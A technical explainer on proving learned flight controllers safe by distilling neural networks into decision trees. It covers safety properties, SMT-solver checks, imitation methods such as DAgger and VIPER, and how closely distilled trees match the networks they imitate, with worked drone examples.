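# Formal verification of learned flight controllers through interpretable tree surrogates

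## Learned flight controllers and what it means to prove one safe

A flight controller is software that turns measurements of an aircraft's motion into commands for its motors or control surfaces, many times a second. In a learned flight controller, a neural network computes these commands, and its behaviour comes from training rather than from control equations written by an engineer. Formal verification means trying to prove, by mathematics or exhaustive logical search, that the controller never behaves in certain ways. Such proofs are hard to obtain for neural networks, so one approach is to train a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate the network, and then prove things about the tree. The network is called the teacher network, the tree is called the surrogate tree, and training the tree on the network's outputs is called distillation.

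### What a flight controller does

Flight control usually works in layers. A planner picks waypoints, and a trajectory tracker computes the thrust and rotation needed to follow the path between them. An attitude controller holds the tilt and heading that the tracker specifies, and the motors or control surfaces carry out the resulting commands. Collision avoidance sits above these layers and calls for a turn or a climb when another aircraft comes too close.

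A learned network can operate at any level of a flight controller. In much of the drone work that *Physics-Aware End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Quadcopter Control with Actuator Dynamics* (2026) surveys, the network chooses waypoints or velocities, while in other work it commands thrust and turning moments. In *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the network sends a total thrust and desired rotation rates to a small Crazyflie drone, whose conventional onboard controllers track them. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides control similarly, running the learned part 50 times a second and the low-level controller 200 times. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) removes the lower layer. Its network commands the four motors directly, 500 times a second, and its drone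 beat three human champions in a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The level matters because a proof about a network that commands rotation rates must also account for the conventional controller that tracks them.

The best-known learned system for collision avoidance is a set of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid an intruder. The networks compress the system's original table of rules from about 2 gigabytes to about 2 megabytes. According to *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022), the compression introduced unsafe regions.

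Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train the drone controllers, works by trial and error. A simulator puts the aircraft in a starting condition, the network outputs an action, the simulator computes what happens next, and a reward function scores the result. Over millions of steps, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The network that Bahnam and colleagues describe takes 24 numbers as input and has three layers of 64 units. Its reward increases with progress towards the next gate and decreases with fast rotation and off-centre passes. A crash ends the attempt and subtracts ten points from the reward. Training therefore balances the risk of a crash against speed, but does not rule crashes out.

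Neural networks were used in flight before this method was applied to aircraft. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that tested them on a modified F-15B between 1999 and 2009. It also says that early designs which left the whole control task to one network, without a model of the aircraft, often lacked a solid mathematical basis for stability.

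### The closed loop, and a small tree

The state is the list of numbers that describes the aircraft at one instant. In the simulator that Bahnam and colleagues built there are 17: position, velocity, orientation, rotation rates and the speeds of the four motors. The action is what the controller commands, and the policy is the rule, learned or designed, that maps the measured state to an action. The control period is the time between one action and the next. The dynamics are the equations that give the next state x′ from the present state x, the action u and a disturbance w such as wind:

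x′ = f(x, u, w)

The policy and the dynamics form the closed loop, each feeding the other. Real aircraft move continuously between one action and the next, so checking safety only at sampled instants can miss a violation. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a quadrotor that is inside its safety corridor at every sampled instant but outside it in between.

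Suppose a drone has to hold a fixed height. Let e be the height error in metres, positive when the drone is too high, and let the action u be a vertical speed in metres per second. A three-leaf tree, with numbers invented for illustration, could first test whether e ≤ −0.5. If so, it reaches a leaf that commands a climb, u = 1. Otherwise, a second node tests whether e ≤ 0.5. If so, the tree reaches a leaf with u = 0, and if not, it reaches a leaf that commands a descent, u = −1. Published trees can be just as small. In their conference slides, Schilling and colleagues showed a three-leaf tree that balances a pole on a cart, with a control period of 0.02 seconds.

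The path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a list of inequalities, and the states that satisfy all of them form that leaf's region. Every state follows exactly one path, so the leaf regions cover the whole state space without overlap. If each leaf holds one fixed action, the policy is piecewise-constant. A leaf can instead hold a linear formula. If the middle leaf above commanded u = −e, the drone would correct small errors gently, and the policy would be piecewise-linear, meaning it applies a linear formula, possibly with a constant added, on each of finitely many regions with flat boundaries.

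A split on one variable gives a boundary parallel to an axis, so the leaf regions are boxes. A split on a weighted sum, say e + 0.4v ≤ 0.5 with v the climb rate, gives a slanted boundary. One slanted split can replace a long staircase of boxes, but boxes are easier to compute with. If the controller and the dynamics are both piecewise-linear, so is the closed loop, because substituting one linear formula into another gives a linear formula. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), which introduced the distillation method VIPER, bases one of its proofs on this fact.

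### Why good test results are not a proof

Testing runs the controller from some starting states and records the outcome. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026), for example, used 100 ten-second trials to evaluate hover controllers trained for six million steps. Even if all 100 trials succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to starting conditions like the ones sampled. Tests on real aircraft involve fewer flights. The most reliable network of Bahnam and colleagues flew 43 times, with a success rate of 88.4%, and most of the mishaps came from development or hardware problems.

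A proof covers every state in a stated set, including the infinitely many that no test visits. Bastani and colleagues distilled a tree that played a simplified version of the video game Pong perfectly in tests, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the tree could lose. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) checked tree policies for the cart-and-pole task that had near-maximal test scores. They could verify none of them for the full 200 steps, and one for only 27. Their method is conservative, so a failed check does not show that the policy is dangerous, but the test scores did not indicate what they could prove.

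### Five properties

"Safe" has several formal meanings, and a proof is only as useful as the property it establishes. We can compare these meanings using the height-holding drone, with a control period of half a second and wind that shifts it by at most 0.1 metres per period. The wind is a bounded disturbance, an unknown influence that always stays within a stated set. The dynamics are then e′ = e + 0.5u + w, with w between −0.1 and 0.1.

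An *input-output rule* constrains a single action: if the input satisfies condition P, the output satisfies condition Q. For example, a rule might require that a collision-avoidance system never advise carrying on when an intruder is close ahead. In the small tree, we can read the rule "if the drone is more than half a metre too high, it descends" directly from the last leaf. Such rules don't involve dynamics, which makes them the easiest of the five to check but also weak, since a series of individually permitted actions can still end in a collision.

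*Invariance* concerns the closed loop. An invariant set is a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside, for instance a band of heights. The band from −0.6 to 0.6 metres is invariant for the small tree, and the proof takes one line per leaf:

- From −0.5 < e ≤ 0.5 the drone holds still, and wind can take the error no further than ±0.6.
- From 0.5 < e ≤ 0.6 it descends half a metre, and the next error lies between −0.1 and 0.2.
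- From −0.6 ≤ e ≤ −0.5 it climbs, and the next error lies between −0.2 and 0.1.

Three cases prove that the system stays safe from every state in the band, under every permitted gust, for all future time. Many published results are weaker and show only that the system stays safe for a fixed number of steps. König and colleagues also define safety this way. At 500 actions a second, 200 steps cover 0.4 seconds of flight.

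A *reach-avoid property* requires the aircraft to reach a goal set without first entering a forbidden set, as when landing or flying down a corridor. If the small drone starts 3 metres too high, it descends at least 0.4 metres each period until it nears the band. It therefore arrives within six periods, and it never overshoots to a metre too low. Schilling and colleagues pose the same kind of problem for their quadrotor model, which has 30 control periods to reach the goal.

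*Stability* means that an aircraft starting near a target state settles there, as a drone should return to level hover after a push. The small tree is not stable, because with no wind and an error of 0.3 metres, the middle leaf commands nothing and the error stays at 0.3 metres. Replacing that leaf with the linear leaf u = −e makes the error halve every period and tend to zero. The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and always decreasing along the aircraft's path. For the linear leaf, e² is such a function.

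*Local robustness* means that small changes in the measured state leave the action unchanged, so that a slightly wrong altimeter reading does not turn a descent into a climb. At e = 1.2 the small tree tolerates any measurement error below 0.7 metres, and at e = 0.51 it tolerates barely a centimetre. Bastani and colleagues studied this property mainly because it can be checked when the dynamics are unknown, but it does not establish that the unchanged action is the right one.

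### What a solver does, and why networks are hard for it

For larger trees, a program has to do the case analysis. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver decides whether a logical formula over numbers has a solution. To check a property, we give the solver the negation of that property. *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form for a rule that any input satisfying P must produce an output satisfying Q. The solver searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. If no such input exists, the rule holds. If the solver finds one, that input is a counterexample.

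To check that the height band is invariant, the formula requires e to be inside the band, w to be between −0.1 and 0.1, the action to match one of the three leaves, and e′ to be outside the band. It has no solution. If the wind limit rises to 0.2, the solver can return e = 0.5 and w = 0.2, which give e′ = 0.7. To check several steps, engineers "unroll" the loop by making one copy of the policy and dynamics for each time step, as *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes. Three leaves over ten steps allow 59,049 leaf sequences, though a good solver discards most of them in bulk.

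Many neural networks are piecewise-linear too. Their units compute the function ReLU, which passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. For any fixed pattern of units that are on and off, the whole network is one linear formula. A network with 192 such units, the size that Bahnam and colleagues flew, has 2¹⁹² on-off patterns, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. (Half of their six competition networks used the smooth function tanh instead, so those are not piecewise-linear.) Most patterns never occur, but verification requires establishing which. In *Extending Neural Network Verification* (2023), an exact check of one rule on one ACAS Xu network ended with 71,930 separate output sets, while checking the same rule on another network in the family produced 189.

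Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so the worst-case running time of every known method grows extremely fast with network size. Typical cases may be faster. Their solver postpones deciding whether a unit is on or off, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that for many units it never has to decide.

A single action is much easier to verify for a tree than for a network, because each leaf requires only one small set of linear inequalities. Bastani and colleagues measured local robustness at five states of a 769-node tree for Atari Pong in under three seconds each. For a network that plays the same game, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. That comparison dates from 2018, and faster network verifiers have followed. The tree's advantage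 also shrinks when the controller is verified in closed loop. Schilling and colleagues proved that the reach-avoid problem for tree policies is undecidable over unlimited time, even with very simple dynamics, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Over a limited time it is PSPACE-complete, which is at least as hard as NP-complete. Particular trees can still have short proofs, as the height-holding tree does.

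### From a proved tree to a safe aircraft

A safety argument that runs through a surrogate tree needs three claims:

1. The tree satisfies the property in the model.
2. The deployed controller behaves like the tree.
3. The model covers the real aircraft.

Solvers and similar tools can establish the claim about the tree, and everything in the worked example so far belongs there.

Engineers who deploy the tree itself need only make sure that the software implements it correctly, but those who deploy the teacher network need a separate argument that it behaves like the tree, because the two can differ in ways that affect safety. The losing position that the solver found for the Pong tree was harmless for its teacher network, and a network can equally well have a fault that its tree lacks. The usual evidence is fidelity, the share of sampled states on which tree and network choose the same action.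 *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports 97.9% fidelity and supports the step from tree to network with simulated runs of the network, which are tests, not proof. A controller that acted 50 times a second and differed from its tree on 2.1% of those actions would depart from the proved behaviour about once a second. Most such departures may be harmless, but fidelity doesn't measure whether they are.

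No solver can check whether the model covers the real aircraft, because that is a question about physics. The invariance proof for the small drone is correct, but it gives no guarantee when gusts move the drone by 0.2 metres per period. Bahnam and colleagues met the same problem at full scale. They trained their racing networks in simulators with randomly varied physical parameters, then compared the forces, moments and motor speeds from their fastest lap with a model whose parameters could vary by 30%. The measurements mostly stayed within the model's limits but sometimes exceeded them. The drone kept flying, but a proof that assumed those limits would not have applied at those times. Their simulator also did not accurately model errors in the drone's camera-based position estimate, and those errors caused some of the real crashes.

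## How a tree is distilled from a network, and how closely it matches

The method engineers use to build a surrogate tree determines how closely the tree follows the teacher network. It also determines the tree's size, and therefore how hard the tree is to verify. In the simplest method, plain imitation, engineers run the network in a simulator, record the state and the network's action at every control period, and fit a tree to these pairs.

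### Fitting a tree to recorded runs

The tree is usually fitted with CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm that Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. CART starts with all recorded states in one group. It tries every threshold on every variable and keeps the split that produces the two least mixed groups, so that the states in each group mostly share an action. A common measure of mixing is the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of the actions. CART then splits each group in the same way until all the states in each group share an action or the tree reaches a size limit. If the actions are numbers rather than categories, CART minimises squared error instead, and each leaf outputs the average action of its group.

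Suppose the teacher for the height-holding drone follows the earlier three-leaf rule, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. A short recording contains six states: −0.9 and −0.6 (climb), −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 (hold), and 0.8 (descend). The impurity of the whole group is 0.61. A split between −0.6 and −0.2 lowers the average impurity to 0.25, more than any other split does, so CART makes it first and then separates 0.4 from 0.8. Standard versions put each threshold halfway between neighbouring samples, which gives −0.4 and 0.6. The tree agrees with the teacher on all six recorded states, but at e = 0.6 it chooses hold where the teacher would choose descend. A gust can then carry the drone to 0.7 metres, outside the band that was invariant for the original rule.

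More samples near the thresholds would shrink this error, but the recordings would still contain only states that the teacher reaches. A good teacher rarely lets a drone tilt far, so its flights include few recoveries from a large tilt. Once the tree makes a mistake, the drone can enter states that the data do not cover, where the tree is likely to make more mistakes.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how a learner's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the probability that the learner disagrees with its teacher on the states the teacher visits, and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Over T steps, the learner's total loss can exceed the teacher's by as much as T²ε, because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and raise the loss at every step after it. A drone that acts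 50 times a second takes 500 steps in ten seconds. With ε = 0.001, we would expect half a mistake in that time if mistakes did not compound, but T²ε is 250. The bound is a worst case, although on some problems the extra loss does grow in proportion to T².

The same paper shows the effect in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A simple linear controller learned to copy a human's steering from the screen image. Training it on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of times it fell off the track, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of how to recover from a mistake.

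### Training on the states that the tree visits

DAgger (dataset aggregation), proposed by Ross and colleagues, collects data while the learner is in control. In the first round, the teacher acts and the algorithm fits a learner to the recorded data. In each later round, the learner acts, and the teacher labels every state the learner reaches with the action the teacher would have taken there. The algorithm adds these state-action pairs to the earlier data and fits a new learner to all of it. Finally, it returns the learner that performed best in validation.

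If the tree lets a drone tip over, the next round's training data include those tipping states, labelled with the teacher's corrections. A human teacher would find this labelling tedious, but a neural network can label any state almost instantly. In the kart game, the DAgger learner stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each.

The early learners can be bad enough to waste data. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., they often got stuck against an obstacle and recorded the same situation repeatedly. Letting the teacher take some of the actions in the early rounds raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. DAgger would also require an unfinished tree to fly the drone, so in practice the data come from a simulator and include the simulator's errors.

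*Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, by Paleja, Niu and colleagues, compares plain imitation with DAgger for training trees on six simulated tasks. Lunar Lander, in which a small spacecraft lands using its thrusters, is the closest of the six to flight. On that task, plain imitation produced a 256-leaf tree that scored −285.5, and DAgger produced a 32-leaf tree that scored 184.7. On an inverted pendulum, plain imitation scored 155.0 with 256 leaves, and DAgger scored 776.6 with 32. DAgger did better on five of the six tasks, and plain imitation was ahead by about 1% on the sixth, a single-lane traffic ring.

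DAgger has a guarantee of its own. Let J be a policy's expected total cost, and let ε now be the disagreement on the states that the learners visit. The best learner then satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + u·T·ε + a term that does not grow with T

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. When the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. When one wrong action ruins the rest of the flight, as it can, for example, just above the ground, u is about as large as T and the bound is no better than the one for plain imitation.

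### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts every disagreement equally, even though a wrong command near the ground matters far more than one at altitude. VIPER, the 2018 method of Bastani and colleagues, uses the teacher's estimates of future reward to distinguish these states. V(s) is the expected total reward if the teacher acts from state s onwards. Q(s,a) is the expected total if the drone first takes action a and the teacher acts from then on. The expected reward lost through the tree's choice in state s is therefore V(s) − Q(s, tree's action). Bastani and colleagues proved that the average of this loss over the states the tree visits, multiplied by the number of time steps T, is exactly the difference in total reward between teacher and tree.

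That cost is hard to minimise directly, so VIPER gives each state a weight based on the worst available action:

weight(s) = V(s) − min Q(s,a), with the minimum taken over all actions a

Take a drone that is sinking 0.3 metres above the ground, with invented values of 90 for a climb, 40 for holding and 0 for a descent. The weight is 90. At a height of 20 metres the values might be 90, 89 and 88, which gives a weight of 2. Each round of VIPER then proceeds as follows:

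1. Run the current policy for several episodes. In the first round this is the teacher network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every visited state with the teacher's action, and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new dataset from this collection, choosing each pair with a probability proportional to its weight.
4. Fit a tree to the new dataset with CART.

After the last round, VIPER returns the tree that did best in cross-validation. In the example, step 3 draws the state near the ground 45 times as often as the one at altitude, so CART puts more of its splits where mistakes do more harm. Resampling also lets VIPER use CART unchanged. However, the weight doesn't distinguish between wrong actions in the same state. Near the ground, holding would be much less harmful than descending, but VIPER penalises both equally.

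Many networks output only a probability for each action, not an estimate of Q, so VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q. A state gets a large weight if the network assigns a very low probability to some action there, so the weighting is useful only to the extent that low-probability actions are bad.

Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if a wrong action there forfeits all later reward. Their example is a row of states with the start in the middle. Stepping down near the left end earns a reward of T, and reaching the right end earns T − α, where α is between 0 and 1. The best policy, which serves as the teacher, goes left and then steps down. With a horizon of T = 99 steps, a policy that always goes left agrees with the teacher 99% of the time but earns nothing, because it misses the step down. A policy that always goes right agrees only 1% of the time but earns more than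 98. The better of these two policies can therefore be identified only if each disagreement is weighted by the reward it loses.

The corresponding guarantee is

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T·ε_w + a term that grows at most very slowly with T

where ε_w is the weighted training error. The factor u has not vanished entirely, since the weights inside ε_w play its part. But the extra cost now grows only in proportion to T if the learner is accurate on critical states, whereas DAgger's bound can grow with T² however accurate the learner is there.

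The theorem covers an idealised algorithm that Bastani and colleagues call Q-DAgger, and they describe the tree version as heuristic. The proof requires a learner whose training error is convex, so that an algorithm can reliably find its minimum. Decision trees have no such error function, and CART chooses its splits one at a time without looking ahead. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with the square of the horizon, while the run for Atari Pong used 80. Even the idealised guarantee concerns average reward, so it would not rule out a crash from an unusual starting state.

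### Tree size against performance

The strongest evidence for VIPER's weighting comes from 2018 results on Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21. VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, and DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20 the sizes were 127 and 3,459 nodes, and for a score of 0 they were 31 and 127. VIPER therefore needed about six times as many nodes to go from 20 to 21. Tree size also affected verification time, with robustness checks taking more than ten times as long on the large DAgger tree as on the VIPER tree.

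The Pong teacher worked from screen images, while the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball. A tree can imitate a network that has different inputs if something else reliably extracts those numbers. For a drone whose teacher flies by camera, a position estimator would supply them, and a proof about the tree would have to assume that the estimator is right.

Bastani and colleagues also distilled a controller for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with continuous commands for every joint. The tree had 9,757 nodes and a return (the total reward over an episode) of 4,014, about 96% of the network's 4,189. It was too large to read as a whole, and the paper reports no proof about it. Balancing a pole on a cart needed only three nodes. None of these systems is an aircraft, but a quadrotor with 17 state variables and four motor commands has more in common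 with the half-cheetah than with the pole, which suggests that a faithful tree for low-level flight control would be large.

VIPER's advantage may also shrink when the tree has to be small. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that a simpler method, close to DAgger, produced small trees that performed about as well as VIPER's. A small tree may have too few leaves to capture the detail around critical states that VIPER's weighting is meant to add.

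### Thrust and other continuous commands

Pong has three actions, but thrust can take any value between zero and full power. A tree with constant leaves can output at most as many thrust values as it has leaves, so it quantises the command. A quadrotor hovers when its thrust equals its weight, so if no leaf holds exactly that value, the tree has to alternate between slightly too much thrust and slightly too little.

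We can see the effect in the height-holding drone by removing the middle leaf, so that the tree commands a climb when e ≤ 0 and a descent otherwise. With no wind and a half-second control period, a drone that starts at e = 0.1 alternates forever between 0.1 and −0.4, which engineers call a limit cycle. On a real aircraft, such rapid switching wears the motors. Motors also take time to change speed, so the thrust would lag behind the command, an effect that a simple model leaves out.

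Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, observed this switching in a master's seminar project on a simulated cart and pole. Their teacher network applied a smoothly varying force between −3 and 3. They distilled it into a tree of depth 7, which limits the tree to 128 leaves and therefore 128 force levels. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes by rapidly switching the force's direction. This made the pole swing between two angles, while under the network it stood nearly still.

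The physics-aware part of the method is an extra input for the tree, θ + K·ω, where θ is the pole's angle, ω is its angular velocity and K is a constant. Classical controllers use the same combination because a tilted pole that is already swinging back needs less correction than one that is still falling. A test on this input splits the θ–ω plane along a slanted line, so the tree needs fewer leaves, but its regions are no longer boxes.

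To include recoveries in the training data, Al-Tamari and Kadour added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording. The noise pushed the pole close to failure, and they recorded how the teacher corrected it. This method is simpler than DAgger, but the states reached through random noise may differ from those the tree reaches, because the tree's errors are systematic.

The paper does not establish its claim about stability. It describes the bounded swing as mathematically proven, but 50 simulated runs cannot prove it. It also reports a swing of about ±0.5 radians, although an episode should fail at ±0.209, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. We would expect the switching itself, because each leaf of the tree outputs a constant action.

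Linear leaves address the cause because the correction can shrink with the error, as it did with u = −e in the height-holding drone. Bastani and colleagues distilled a three-node tree with linear leaves from a classical optimal controller, rather than a neural network, and the tree achieved the maximum score on the cart and pole. Paleja and colleagues compared constant and linear leaves in trees that they trained without a teacher. On Lunar Lander, a tree with 32 constant leaves scored 192.4. A tree with eight linear leaves and 165 parameters scored 300.5, about the same as a network with 68,610 parameters (298.5). When they limited each linear formula to a single state variable, the score fell to 190.1, so most of the benefit came from combining several variables in one formula.

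On two of the traffic tasks, trees with full linear leaves scored slightly lower than trees with constant leaves. Linear leaves also do not make the command fully smooth, because the formulas in two neighbouring leaves can give different values at their shared boundary. A drone hovering near such a boundary could still switch back and forth between the two formulas.

### What fidelity measures show and miss

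Fidelity matters most when the network flies and the tree only stands in for it in the proof. Researchers measure it in several ways.

The most common measure is action agreement, which depends heavily on which states the researchers sample. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees* (Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues, 2020) uses an even grid over the state space. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, trees that agreed with the network on about 80% of the 10,000 grid points performed about as well as the network. In the cart-and-pole task, agreement and performance were not so clearly related for some of the trees. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that many grid states rarely occur in real runs, so agreement on them is a poor guide to behaviour. Sampling from the network's own runs avoids that problem but,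 like plain imitation, leaves out the states that the tree's mistakes lead to.

Even on well-chosen states, agreement does not measure how much a disagreement affects performance. A tree can match its teacher 99% of the time and still fail completely, as in the row of states above, while a tree that matches 80% of the time can perform as well as the teacher.

Exact agreement is too strict a test for continuous commands, so Al-Tamari and Kadour measured the average squared difference between the tree's force and the network's, and the correlation between them. These measures can hide the direction of the errors. Errors that alternate in sign largely cancel out over a flight, but errors of the same size that all point one way push the aircraft steadily to one side.

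Return measures the whole closed loop, so it reflects the consequences of mistakes, but it misses anything that the reward leaves out. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree moved the cart quite differently from its teacher but matched the teacher's perfect return, because the reward counted only the steps for which the pole stayed up. Dahlin and colleagues started a tree and its teacher from each of many states and compared the rewards that followed. In Mountain Car, this finer measure predicted a tree's overall performance less well than simple agreement did.

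Return is also an average, so it can hide rare failures. One of the VIPER trees that König and colleagues examined for the cart-and-pole task violated the safety limit from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about one chance in 8,000 of finding such a state. Most distillation papers test far fewer episodes.

Closed-loop metrics other than return measure the motion directly. Al-Tamari and Kadour propose the share of successful episodes, the largest deviation from upright and the number of times per second that the force changes direction. For a drone, these last two would show an oscillation around hover that is not visible in the return. They are the most informative of these measures for flight, but they too describe only the simulated runs. To carry a proof from the tree to the network, engineers would need a limit on the difference between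 the two across a whole region of states, which sampling cannot provide.

### Training a tree without a teacher

Another option is to train a tree directly by reinforcement learning and deploy it, which leaves no network to match. But reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through many small adjustments, guided by the slope (gradient) of the expected reward. A tree's yes-or-no tests have no useful slope, because moving a threshold slightly changes nothing until a state crosses it, and then the action jumps. Bastani and colleagues tried an older method that refits a tree at every step. On the cart and pole, it averaged only 104.3 out of 200, even after 200,000 practice runs.

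One workaround is a soft tree, which follows both branches of every split and blends the results, so it has gradients everywhere. After training, researchers harden the tree by replacing the blended splits with ordinary yes-or-no tests, which can make the policy much worse. In tests by Marton and colleagues, soft trees scored a perfect 500 on the cart-pole balancing task before hardening and 128 after.

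SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, keeps the tree hard throughout, meaning that each test gives a definite yes or no on a single variable whenever the tree chooses an action. To calculate adjustments, the training algorithm treats each test as a smooth S-shaped curve and follows its slope. The tree starts at depth 7 with 255 nodes, and pruning removes the branches that no state can reach. A full neural network estimates future reward during training but is not part of the finished controller.

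Marton and colleagues used five simulated control tasks to compare SYMPOL with trees distilled from a network. Higher scores are better, and the node counts are averages across tasks.

| Controller | Nodes | Cart and pole | Acrobot | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL tree | 50.5 | 500 | −80 | −57 | 94 | −323 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 60.3 | 446 | −97 | −197 | 97 | −1,251 |
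| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 291.6 | 476 | −75 | −150 | 96 | −854 |
| Neural network | – | 500 | −72 | 241 | 95 | −191 |

SYMPOL clearly beat distillation on Lunar Lander and the pendulum, with trees much smaller than the depth-8 distilled trees. Marton and colleagues measured the performance lost between training and use as the drop in average reward divided by the spread of rewards, and they count anything above 0.8 as large. The loss was 3.4 for distilled trees of depth 5, 2.5 for those of depth 8, and practically zero for SYMPOL. These figures are for small trees, and the half-cheetah result shows that a very large distilled tree can stay close to its teacher.

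The Lunar Lander results are less encouraging for flight, with SYMPOL scoring −57 and the network 241. Marton and colleagues warn that their method may not suit tasks governed by physical relationships. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats the view that trees work best on categorical tasks, where splits on one variable at a time fit naturally. SYMPOL's leaves also output constants, so its continuous commands still change in steps.

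The interpretable continuous control trees of Paleja and colleagues use a similar training trick but allow linear leaves, and with those leaves they matched a large network on Lunar Lander. The two papers used different versions of that task, so their scores are not directly comparable. Direct training did not always beat distillation in Paleja and colleagues' tests. With constant leaves, the directly trained trees scored 984.0 on the inverted pendulum, against 776.6 for trees distilled with DAgger, but 1,003.8 against 1,113.8 on a figure-of-eight traffic task.

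Training a tree directly does not make it safe either. Of the six high-scoring trees that König and colleagues failed to verify for 200 steps, three came from SYMPOL and three from VIPER. Trees that can learn from gradients do have one practical advantage, which is that after a failed check they can continue training from the states where the proof failed. König and colleagues repair them this way.

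## Proofs by logic solver on piecewise-linear models

If the tree and the dynamics are both piecewise-linear, engineers can write every possible run of a fixed length as one logical formula and use an SMT solver to search it for a violation. Researchers have done this mostly for video games, balancing tasks, logistics puzzles and a ground robot, none of which flies. The nearest case to a flight controller is a collision-avoidance adviser, which researchers checked without modelling how the aircraft moves.

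### From a tree to a formula

Each leaf of the tree contributes one formula for the action, and each mode of the dynamics contributes one linear formula for the next state. Substituting the action into the dynamics divides the state space into regions S₁ to Sₖ, where k is at most the number of leaves times the number of modes. In region Sᵢ the next state is Aᵢs + bᵢ, with Aᵢ a fixed matrix and bᵢ a fixed vector. One control period then becomes a list of k statements, all of which must hold:

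if s(t−1) is in Sᵢ, then s(t) = Aᵢ·s(t−1) + bᵢ

The state is in only one region at a time, so only that region's statement constrains the next state, and the others are true by default. Bastani and colleagues join these statements with "or", but the encoding needs "and". This must be a misprint, because with "or" the next state could be anything and the solver could not have proved their results.

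The complete formula for T periods joins these pieces:

(s(0) is an allowed start) and (period 1) and … and (period T) and (the run violates the property)

Each period can also have its own disturbance variable w(t), limited to the permitted range. The solutions to the formula are then exactly the violating flights in the model, each with a value for every state and gust. If the solver shows that no solution exists, it has proved the property for all permitted starts and gusts over T periods. The formula describes the states only at control instants, so motion between those instants needs a separate check.

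To search for a solution, the solver picks a region for each period, which leaves a set of linear inequalities that it can decide exactly. When the inequalities contradict one another, a few of them are usually enough to cause the conflict. The solver records those few and skips any other sequence of regions that produces them. There are finitely many sequences, so the search always ends, although it may take too long to be useful.

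### A climb-rate controller, leaf by leaf

Suppose a drone has to keep its climb rate v near zero, with v in metres per second and a control period of 0.1 seconds. The controller commands an acceleration u, and wind adds an acceleration w of at most 0.5 metres per second squared in either direction:

v′ = v + 0.1(u + w)

The tree has three leaves. It commands u = +2 if v ≤ −0.2, u = 0 if −0.2 < v ≤ 0.2, and u = −2 otherwise. We can show that the band from −0.25 to 0.25 is invariant by taking the leaves in turn:

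- From −0.25 ≤ v ≤ −0.2, the tree accelerates upwards, so v′ = v + 0.2 + 0.1w, which lies between −0.10 and 0.05.
- From −0.2 < v ≤ 0.2, the tree commands nothing, so v′ = v + 0.1w, which lies between −0.25 and 0.25.
- From 0.2 < v ≤ 0.25, the tree accelerates downwards, so v′ = v − 0.2 + 0.1w, which lies between −0.05 and 0.10.

The next climb rate is inside the band in every case, and the same argument applies at every later step, so the drone never leaves the band.

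A solver reaches the same result by searching for a v inside the band and a permitted w that give a v′ outside the band, and finding none. With three leaves and two ways out of the band, there are six cases. For the middle leaf and an exit at the top, the inequalities are v ≤ 0.2, w ≤ 0.5 and v′ > 0.25, with v′ = v + 0.1w. Adding the first to a tenth of the second gives v′ ≤ 0.25, which contradicts the third. The other five cases fail in the same way. A much simpler program can recheck this arithmetic, so engineers need not rely on the solver alone.

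Although this formula covers only one period, the result holds for unlimited time. A formula for ten periods guarantees only those ten. However, someone has to propose the right band. For the band from −0.22 to 0.22, the solver would return v = 0.2 and w = 0.5, which give v′ = 0.25, outside the band. The band of ±0.25 has no margin, since the drone can reach its edge exactly. Solvers for linear formulas typically use exact fractions, while flight software rounds its numbers, so in practice an engineer would prove a slightly wider band, such as ±0.26.

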